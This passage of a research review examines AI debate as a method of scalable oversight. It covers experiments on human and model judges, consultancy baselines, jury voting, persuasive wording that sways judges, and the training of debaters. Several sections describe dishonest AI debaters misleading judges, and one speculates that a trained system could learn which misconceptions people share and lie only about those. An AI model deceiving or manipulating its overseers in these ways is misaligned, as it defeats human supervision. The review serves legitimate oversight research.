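| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and a statistically non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics (*p* = 0.2). Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though that difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

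Mainstream judges moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15 per cent of sessions in both debate and consultancy. But they gave up a right answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and only 8.6 per cent of debates. Debate helped mainly because the opponent stopped a dishonest adviser from talking judges out of a right answer.

In the final version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported a lead for debate of 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was ten points, so the 4 per cent figure is presumably for climate change.

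This is a weaker test of the 2018 worry than it appears, because the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before any debate. Their general outlook therefore did not reliably lead them to wrong answers. For instance, someone who distrusts masks will readily accept the true claim that cloth masks work less well than other kinds.

Debate works less well on judges who are confident in a wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues had feared, but it still corrects some of them. When judges began with a wrong answer and at least 70 per cent confidence, debate brought them to the right one a third of the time, compared with 62 per cent of the time when their confidence was 40 per cent or less. Consultancy corrected 42 per cent of the confident mistakes, although the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

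Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when their stated confidence was above 80 per cent. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, barely better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

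As in the story experiments, debate's lead over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right about 84 per cent of the time with a truthful consultant and 37 per cent with an untruthful one, calculated from the counts that Rahman and colleagues published. If the consultant told the truth on more than about 70 per cent of questions, judges would do better with consultancy than they did with debate.

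Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the debates in character, giving it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew about the character and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without a character was right 69.8 per cent. Rahman and colleagues suggest that AI judges given characters could help supervise advanced models.

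But the characters did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdicts 66.1 per cent of the time in character and 67.9 per cent without. Two judges with accuracies of 78 and 70 per cent would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The characters may make a machine judge more accurate, but experimenters can't use them as a substitute for people who hold those beliefs.

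### Starting from a false belief

Carro and colleagues wanted about half of their judges to start from a false belief. For each of their ten topics, they wrote a true general statement and a false one. For supersonic aircraft, the judge first chose between a statement that humans have developed them and one that nobody has managed to. The judge then chose between two specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after deciding that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever flown will probably pick the false one.

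Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, writing up to 100 words each per round. Judges read the transcript and answered again. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507, leaving out those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. If too many people in a condition held the same general belief, the researchers removed some of them at random.

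Some participants later discussed the debate with other people or with two language models. The table shows the accuracy of the answers they gave before that discussion.

| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 0.118 |
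| Debate, later discussed with models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 1.0 |

The main result is that debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In debate, 19 judges corrected a mistake and four gave up a right answer, compared with 16 and 18 in consultancy. Consultancy still raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in debate.

The final figure of 57.6 per cent comes from only 92 judges, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47 to 67 per cent. This group alone therefore doesn't show that people do better than a coin toss after a debate. Its judges also happened to start well below 50 per cent, which left more mistakes to correct. The last two rows of the table are in effect repeats of the same experiment, and the gains there were smaller.

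Across the three debate groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Fifty-eight of them corrected a mistake and 25 gave up a right answer, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. Debate therefore helped these judges, but by about ten points rather than sixteen.

In the same pooled counts, accuracy rose from 28 to 44 per cent among people with a false general belief, and from 65 to 70 per cent among those with a true one. Debate helped the first group more, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the 2018 worry. But most people with a false general belief still chose the false statement after reading both sides.

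### Does the correction carry over to a related claim?

If a debate about American policy convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, that person should also do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 judges, who answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about flight bans, for example, the final question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

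Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. Carro and colleagues compared the second figure with guessing and got a *p* value of 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests they had run. Without the correction, it would have been about 0.14. Neither value supports their conclusion that the benefit of debate transfers across related topics.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether the last question was the one debated or a related one (57.6 against 58.4 per cent), which could suggest that the correction carried over to related questions. But the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 15 points in either direction, so the two figures might be close by chance. The before and after figures also come from different questions, so part of the rise might only mean that some questions were easier. Judges with a true general belief scored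 slightly lower on the second question (73.2 to 70.7 per cent), while those with a false one went from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent. We would expect this pattern if the correction did carry over, but a larger trial would have to confirm it.

### Machine judges with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models that score lower than the debater on general benchmarks. Most of the larger ones could already answer the questions correctly.

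| Machine judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Two other small models also got worse. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy too, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debate could add little, while the dishonest debater could mislead the models on many answers they would otherwise have got right.

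To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with the false belief.

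It is doubtful that this resembles a person changing their mind, because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been balancing these conflicting instructions. The claim in their paper's title, that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not, is too sweeping for results that varied this much between models.

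### Juries

A single judge may be careless or prejudiced, so an obvious remedy is to use several. The value of this depends on why judges make mistakes. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

If three jurors judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each has a 44 per cent chance, the majority is right only 41 per cent of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction more generally. A method of supervision can overcome random noise in human answers by collecting enough of them, but it must also withstand systematic human errors.

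Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, predictable errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury might reduce this risk if its members are diverse enough not to share the same errors. If they share them, a larger jury won't help. Voudouris and colleagues left several questions open, including whether jurors should confer, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether a jury should include both people and machines.

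Carro and colleagues simulated jury votes after the experiment by sorting individual verdicts into 72 groups of three. The three people in each group had read a debate on the same question. Most members held the true general belief in half the groups and the false one in the other half. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it.

They also weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so one judge who was 90 per cent confident would outvote two who were each 40 per cent confident. Weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent (*p* = 0.028), the highest final figure in the human experiments. But this was 47 correct groups out of 72, compared with 45 for simple voting, so the weighting may not have helped. Simple voting did about as well as the formula predicts for three independent judges who are each right 58.6 per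 cent of the time.

With weighted votes, groups in which most members began with the false belief were still wrong more often than right. Their accuracy rose from 19.4 to 44.4 per cent, while that of the other groups rose from 72.2 to 86.1 per cent. Voudouris and colleagues would expect this from jurors who share a mistake. A developer who doesn't know which questions people are systematically wrong about can't tell which kind of jury they have.

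Discussion didn't help either. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a text chat for three to ten minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the mixed condition, one person talked to two language models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain, and confidence rose again.

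### When the minority is right

Larger experiments with machine jurors show that discussion can do harm. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven models, told some to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and let them exchange arguments after reading the debate. When all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave way to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, the outnumbered juror abandoned a correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

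In the panels of three that didn't have to agree, correct minorities reported slightly higher confidence than incorrect ones. Panels did worse when they had to agree. Their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion, mainly because panels that had begun with a majority for the true belief were talked out of it.

The pattern reversed when the jurors were different models with different invented backgrounds. Incorrect minorities gave in to the majority more often than correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. This fits the argument for diverse juries, but the panels varied in both model and background, so we can't tell which mattered. Adding more jurors had no clear effect.

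Carro and colleagues suggest that their finding that correct minorities gave in could challenge the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. This seems to be weak evidence against the premise, because the jurors were told what to believe and were not debating to win. Carro and colleagues also mention that the models may have held on more firmly to the false instruction than to the true one. The human discussions showed no similar pattern, with seven people giving up a right answer and six giving up a wrong one.

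### Checking an AI that is usually right

Judges can also hold a belief about the AI itself. In most debate experiments, consultants are wrong half the time, but in practice people will often check a system they know is right more often than they are themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether a simple form of help would make that checking more effective.

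They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

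The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 74 per cent (*p* = 0.19). GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so a participant who accepted them all without doing any research would have done at least as well.

On average, participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question online, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was correct. Their written explanations show that many took the failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right.

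Part of the problem was the poor quality of the help. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and the experts thought that on average only 39 per cent of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson to the correct answer. An opponent who knew where the mistake was and wanted to expose it could have given a much better pointer, so the result doesn't count against debate.

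Their preliminary experiment came closer to debate. In it, 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, before answering. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who used it were right 69 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also read a one-sided argument for each answer. Reading opposing arguments may have stopped people from making the model's answers worse, but it didn't help them improve on those answers.

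Recchia and colleagues also questioned a result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), which had found that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model even if the person never notices the model making a mistake, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

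They therefore recommend comparing any method of supervision with open consultancy, a baseline proposed by Roger in which the model chooses its own answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten this baseline with an advanced model. The two experiments on belief do not fill this gap, because Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both assigned the consultant's answer.

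### What an accuracy below 60 per cent can support

In the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues' judges fell far short of that, but they worked under much harder conditions. They were untrained, read at most 600 words, and could not question the debaters. The result shows that a short debate can move ordinary people towards the truth on a subject they know little about, though not that their verdicts are good enough to act on.

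Judges' confidence helps only a little in identifying reliable verdicts. Among judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 after a debate, 75 per cent were right, and keeping only their verdicts would discard nearly three quarters of the total.

Training may need less accuracy than a final decision if judges' errors are random, because random errors average out over thousands of debates. If the honest debater wins 58.6 per cent of them, honesty earns more reward than lying. But that figure combines two groups of judges. When judges started from a false belief, the dishonest debater won about 56 per cent of the time, and more training on such verdicts would only reinforce the lie. The debaters in this experiment didn't know what their judges believed, but a system trained on many verdicts could learn which misconceptions are common and lie only about those.

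Carro and colleagues also assigned both statements in advance, so their figures describe performance on typical false claims. A debater free to choose its own lie would look for the one people are most inclined to accept. The experiment did not test this worst case, which Voudouris and colleagues regard as crucial.

The judges' biggest handicap may have been that they could not check the debaters' claims. Judges in earlier experiments had genuine pixels or verified quotations to rely on, but these judges had no equivalent. One debater said that Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." An encyclopaedia would have quickly settled the matter, but Carro and colleagues had told participants not to consult outside sources.

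## Detective stories and the effect of persuasive style

The dispute about Concorde was over a simple fact, but many disputes are about what an agreed fact means. Liu and colleagues at Brown University studied this kind in an October 2026 paper. Two language models argued over which suspect was guilty in a short detective story, and 369 people each read one written debate and chose a side. In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's wording to appeal to a common bias, to test whether style could sway readers regardless of which side was right.

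The stories come from *True Detective* (2022), a collection of 191 puzzles from the website 5 Minute Mystery. The site's readers pick the culprit from a list of suspects, and on average 47 per cent choose correctly on their first attempt.

A detective story gives both debaters the same fixed evidence, so neither can win by knowing more. Its author also plants clues that fit more than one suspect and names the culprit at the end, which lets researchers score the verdicts. In "The Diamond Necklace", for example, a necklace vanishes from a bedroom during a dinner party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, who has a purse and whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, who has large coat pockets and visited a restroom close to the bedroom. Both sides can accept all these facts. Fiona is the thief, and part of the evidence that clears the colonel is that the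 hostess had hung up his coat when he arrived.

### How the debates worked

Each debater used its three turns to set out the facts that favoured its side, make its accusation and then give a rebuttal. The judges never saw the story and could not ask questions. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose the side accusing the real culprit.

For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues made one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones. Half of the altered debates favoured the side accusing the culprit, and half favoured the side accusing an innocent suspect. A style that made the truth clearer would help only the side accusing the culprit, whereas a style that exploits a bias should help both.

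### A shift towards the altered side

The altered wording moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). Judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when the side using it accused the culprit and about 43 per cent when that side accused the innocent suspect (both figures calculated from the published counts). Carro and colleagues found that judges were right 57.6 per cent of the time after debates about science topics. A shift of the same size towards the dishonest side in those debates would eliminate the honest side's lead.

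| Bias the wording appealed to | Judges | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in long arguments | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Weight given to first impressions | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Trust in technical language | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Failure to notice faulty logic | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four types had a statistically significant effect on its own, but the groups were too small for this to mean much. With so few judges, a true effect of 8.6 points would reach significance only about one time in three. The data also cannot show which type works best. The longer arguments contained more evidence from the story, so part of their effect may have come from judges responding reasonably to that evidence.

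Liu and colleagues registered their main hypothesis before the experiment, so they did not choose it to fit the results. The registration did not mention the reading-speed limit that later excluded 29 of the 400 participants.

In the raw percentages, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time in unaltered debates, 66.9 per cent when the first speaker's wording was altered, and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker's was. Compared with the unaltered debates, altering the first speaker's wording gave that side no visible benefit, while altering the second speaker's wording shifted judges 21 points towards the second speaker. The statistical model assumes that both sides benefit equally. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the mismatch may be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of altered debate doesn't depend on those 72 people's choices. The experiment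 therefore gives better evidence that style matters than of how much it adds to an ordinary debate.

### Accuracy without any alteration

Judges of the unaltered debates were right in 37 of 72 cases, or 51 per cent. The true figure could be from about 40 to 63 per cent, so the debates gave judges no detectable help even with their original wording. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time in the debates by Michael and colleagues about hidden stories, where they could ask questions and see verified quotations.

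Votes on the puzzle website give a rough idea of how well people do when they read the full text. The table counts only votes for the two suspects in each debate. Its last column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and includes both altered and unaltered debates.

| Missing item or person | Turn order of the side accusing the culprit | Website votes for the culprit (%) | Debate judges correct (%) |
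|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84 | 72 |
| Necklace | First | 53 | 66 |
| Briefcase | Second | 58 | 29 |
| Trophy | Second | 86 | 51 |

On average, 70 per cent of these website votes were for the culprit. Readers who suspected someone else are missing from the count, so the 70 per cent figure is a loose upper limit on what a debate could achieve.

In the unaltered debates, judges were right 75 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 32 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order and say their design balanced the order. But the order never changed within a story, so the two figures also compare different pairs of stories. The website votes suggest the two pairs were about equally hard to solve from the full text, which makes an order effect more plausible. However, the debates may have left out whatever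 made the trophy story easy. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by producing each debate in both orders.

The puzzles may also have kept accuracy low. *AbductionBench* (2026), a reasoning test that uses the same collection, warns models in its prompt that the obvious reading is usually wrong. In the briefcase story, one of four train porters is a famous thief in disguise. The detective clears the second porter because he forgot a passenger's name and became flustered, and accuses the third partly because he was aloof and wore a well-pressed uniform. A judge who suspects the second porter disagrees with the author but hasn't obviously reasoned badly. The honest debater can't do much to persuade the judge when the evidence for the official answer is this weak.

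### Opponents who couldn't reply

When Liu and colleagues altered one side's wording, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not restate a technical phrase in plain words or point out a gap in the logic. Even in the unaltered debates, the rebuttals followed a fixed plan and did not respond to what the opponent had written. This kept the comparison clean, but it removed the part of debate that is supposed to expose bad arguments. The experiment shows that including an opposing case is not enough to protect judges from persuasive style, but it did not test whether an opponent who can respond would protect them.

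The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others (*p* = 0.014). Noticing the alteration may have weakened its effect, and a live opponent might help more judges to notice it. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges also reported noticing biased arguments almost as often in unaltered debates (49 per cent) as in altered ones (55 per cent).

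Judges who identified the altered side were no more accurate than the rest (52 versus 51 per cent), because the altered side was right about half the time. Attacking only the other side's style would therefore help the judge little, and a dishonest debater could use the same attack against an honest one. A useful reply has to bring the judge back to the evidence.

In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 focused on the colonel's pockets and missed the marks that heels leave in carpet. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence behind each argument. Checklists wouldn't suit every case, since judges in the briefcase and trophy stories hardly ever cited physical evidence. Across all four stories, judges who relied on such evidence still sided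 with the altered debater 69 per cent of the time.

Choosing different judges might not help much either. Judges who said they had debate experience were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those who felt most confident. Judges who were familiar with the particular bias chose the altered side just as often as those who weren't.

Liu and colleagues had also screened the altered debates and regenerated those that failed. Six language models judged each debate, and it passed only if at least one of them moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from wording that had already swayed at least one model, and unscreened persuasive wording would probably have less effect. The models were right in 78 per cent of their verdicts when the altered side accused the culprit and 28 per cent when it accused the innocent suspect, a gap about three times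 as wide as the one for people. The screening accounts for some of the difference between models and people.

Still, training would also select wording that wins, over many more rounds and perhaps with human judges instead of machine ones. So the screened debates are more relevant to AI safety than a random sample would be, and the effect after training could be larger than 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, so they did not test whether models would discover those styles through training.

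This experiment gave a persuasive style to one debater at a time, so the result measures what a debater gains by being the only one to use it. Training would probably teach the style to both. The advantages might then cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence, or the judge might find the whole debate harder to follow. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges became more accurate as debaters on both sides became more persuasive. The two findings are compatible, because a one-sided advantage in style can mislead judges even if better debating on both sides helps them.

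### Contests without a correct answer

Language models have also debated people on questions with no answer key. In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes the usual scoring, in which the audience votes before and after the debate and the side that gains more support wins.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, in 100 such debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing who the debaters were. The raters judged the model the winner 51.2 per cent of the time, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same on most matters of substance,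 such as evidence and originality.

A win in these debates measures only persuasion, because nothing outside the raters' opinions determines which side should have won. A misleading argument that convinces them counts as much as a sound one. Their scores for evidence are also impressions, not checks against a known answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges chose the altered side in 58.6 per cent of the altered debates, which would look like superior debating skill in an Oxford-style contest. But the culprits were known, so the judges' accuracy could be checked, and they were right only 51.5 per cent of the time.

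Audiences respond to more than style. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) predicted the winners of 118 Oxford-style debates with 74 per cent accuracy from content and style, and 66 per cent from style alone. But they estimated an argument's strength from its persuasive effect, so an argument that counts as strong in their model may be false.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of claims made in text conversations about policy. People talked with either an AI system or a human persuader, and AI systems shifted their opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were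 inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt lied to (*r* = 0.05).

Those conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent might have caught some of the errors that listeners missed. But limiting length made a large difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most debate experiments already impose a word limit, which would reduce the advantage a dishonest debater gets from long messages.

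## Debate tasks on which models can be trained

To find out which tactics models discover when trained to win debates, researchers need far more verdicts than people can give. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on the hidden stories in two rounds, each of which needed roughly 10,000 verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected fewer than half that many across all ten of their human experiments.

The work can also be too long for people to judge. In their announcement of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people design the debate's rules and audit the results. Researchers who train debaters therefore rely on a machine judge.

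### What makes a task workable

As in the human experiments, researchers need an answer key, but they keep it out of training and use it to check whether the debaters became more accurate or only more convincing. Good answer keys are hard to find. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report dropping several collections of problems because the official labels were often wrong. One was APPS, which Rein had used in the harder code pilot with human judges. They also dropped collections their models could already solve almost completely, which left debate little to improve.

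The exchanges have to be short, because training repeats them many times and the number of possible exchanges multiplies with every turn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. For each problem, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

The judge should be weaker than the debaters, as people eventually will be, but still able to follow their arguments. In 2024 few models could follow a debate well enough. The NYU Alignment Research Group found that open models made too many errors to judge debates about the stories, and noted that Llama 2 70B had done no better than chance in tests by Khan and colleagues. The group settled on GPT-4-Turbo, which was far stronger than the debaters and was at a disadvantage only because the text was hidden from it.

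### Assigned and chosen answers

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues looked for tasks beyond the hidden stories. They used 128 questions for each of nine tasks and made about five million model calls. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could, and the subjects included arithmetic, logic, common misconceptions and college-level questions with pictures. One set of very hard science questions appeared in both groups, once with an explanatory text for the debaters and once without.

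Debate gave weak results when nothing was hidden from the judges. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the judges were models trained mostly to answer questions directly, and so had little practice at judging debates. They trained neither the judges nor the debaters, but recommended training both next.

They also compared consultants that were assigned an answer with consultants that chose their own. When the consultant chose, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. For example, a judge who accepts 90 per cent of all advice, good or bad, would be accurate 50 per cent of the time if the experimenters assigned the consultant a wrong answer on half the questions, and 74 per cent of the time if the consultant chose its own answers and was right on 80 per cent of questions. The judge is no better at telling right from wrong in the second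 case, so the higher figure reflects what the consultant knows.

Assigned consultancy therefore tests whether a judge can resist a convincing case for a wrong answer. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses its answer, shows how accurate the verdicts would be if people consulted a particular model. The judge in this example is useless for training in both cases. Right and wrong answers each earn the reward 90 per cent of the time, so the reward doesn't push the model towards the right ones.

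### Training debaters on the hidden stories

Anthropic had tried to train debaters by self-play in 2023. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge that the researchers trained on questions with known answers. According to Arnesen and colleagues, that work did not show a significant increase in the judge's accuracy. They tried again in 2024, with assigned answers and the following steps:

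1. They trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Before this, it had agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers.
2. They had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, learn to debate by imitating transcripts from the same two studies.
3. The model then debated a copy of itself, with two speeches per side. On each of its turns, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Every debate therefore had four endings.
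4. The judge read each version and gave a probability that this side was right. A speech's score was the average over the endings that followed from it.
5. Training made the better speech in each pair more likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 with the improved model, adding the new pairs to the old ones.

The size of the difference between two speeches also mattered. If they scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, training aimed for the model to prefer the first with probability

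1 / (1 + e<sup>−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>).

Suppose the judge gives this side 70 and 50 per cent in the endings that follow the first speech, and 40 and 30 per cent in those that follow the second. The speeches' scores are the averages, 0.60 and 0.35, and the target is 85 per cent. If the two scores were nearly equal, the target would be close to 50 per cent and the model would learn very little from the pair.

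Each round of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The reward was the judge's confidence, not whether the debater's answer was correct. Even so, on 433 other questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy. The judge sided with them 36 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent after it.

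The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less. This may explain most of the gain, since the quotations were the judge's only reliable evidence. The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Versions of the debater that won more often with the trained judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what works on one judge.

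However, the NYU Alignment Research Group had found in preliminary tests with one speech per side that accuracy also rose with the model's skill when the two sides did not interact. The contrast between debate and consultancy therefore needs to be replicated. The method also trains a model only to defend whatever answer it is given. A developer would want the model to give better answers of its own, and in most of the 2026 experiments the model writes its own solution.

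### A critic that may agree

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the model that wrote the solution (the proposer), so neither has to argue for something it thinks is false. They compare this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The debate tasks were initially 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Mathematics was added later. The judge had to decide whether the solution was correct. It was always a smaller or older model from the same developer as the debaters.

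Accuracy is a poor measure for this design because proposers are usually right and judges tend to agree with them. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. It gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, however many there are of each. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of times the judge gives that verdict rightly, *f* the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and *m* the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

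Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and one judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its F1 is 120/160, or 0.75, for the verdict "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A second judge accepts 36 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 24 of the 40 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is also 60 per cent, but its F1 scores are 0.64 and 0.55, so its macro-F1 is 0.59. Unlike the first judge, the second can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones to some extent.

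The table gives the macro-F1 scores that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
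| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

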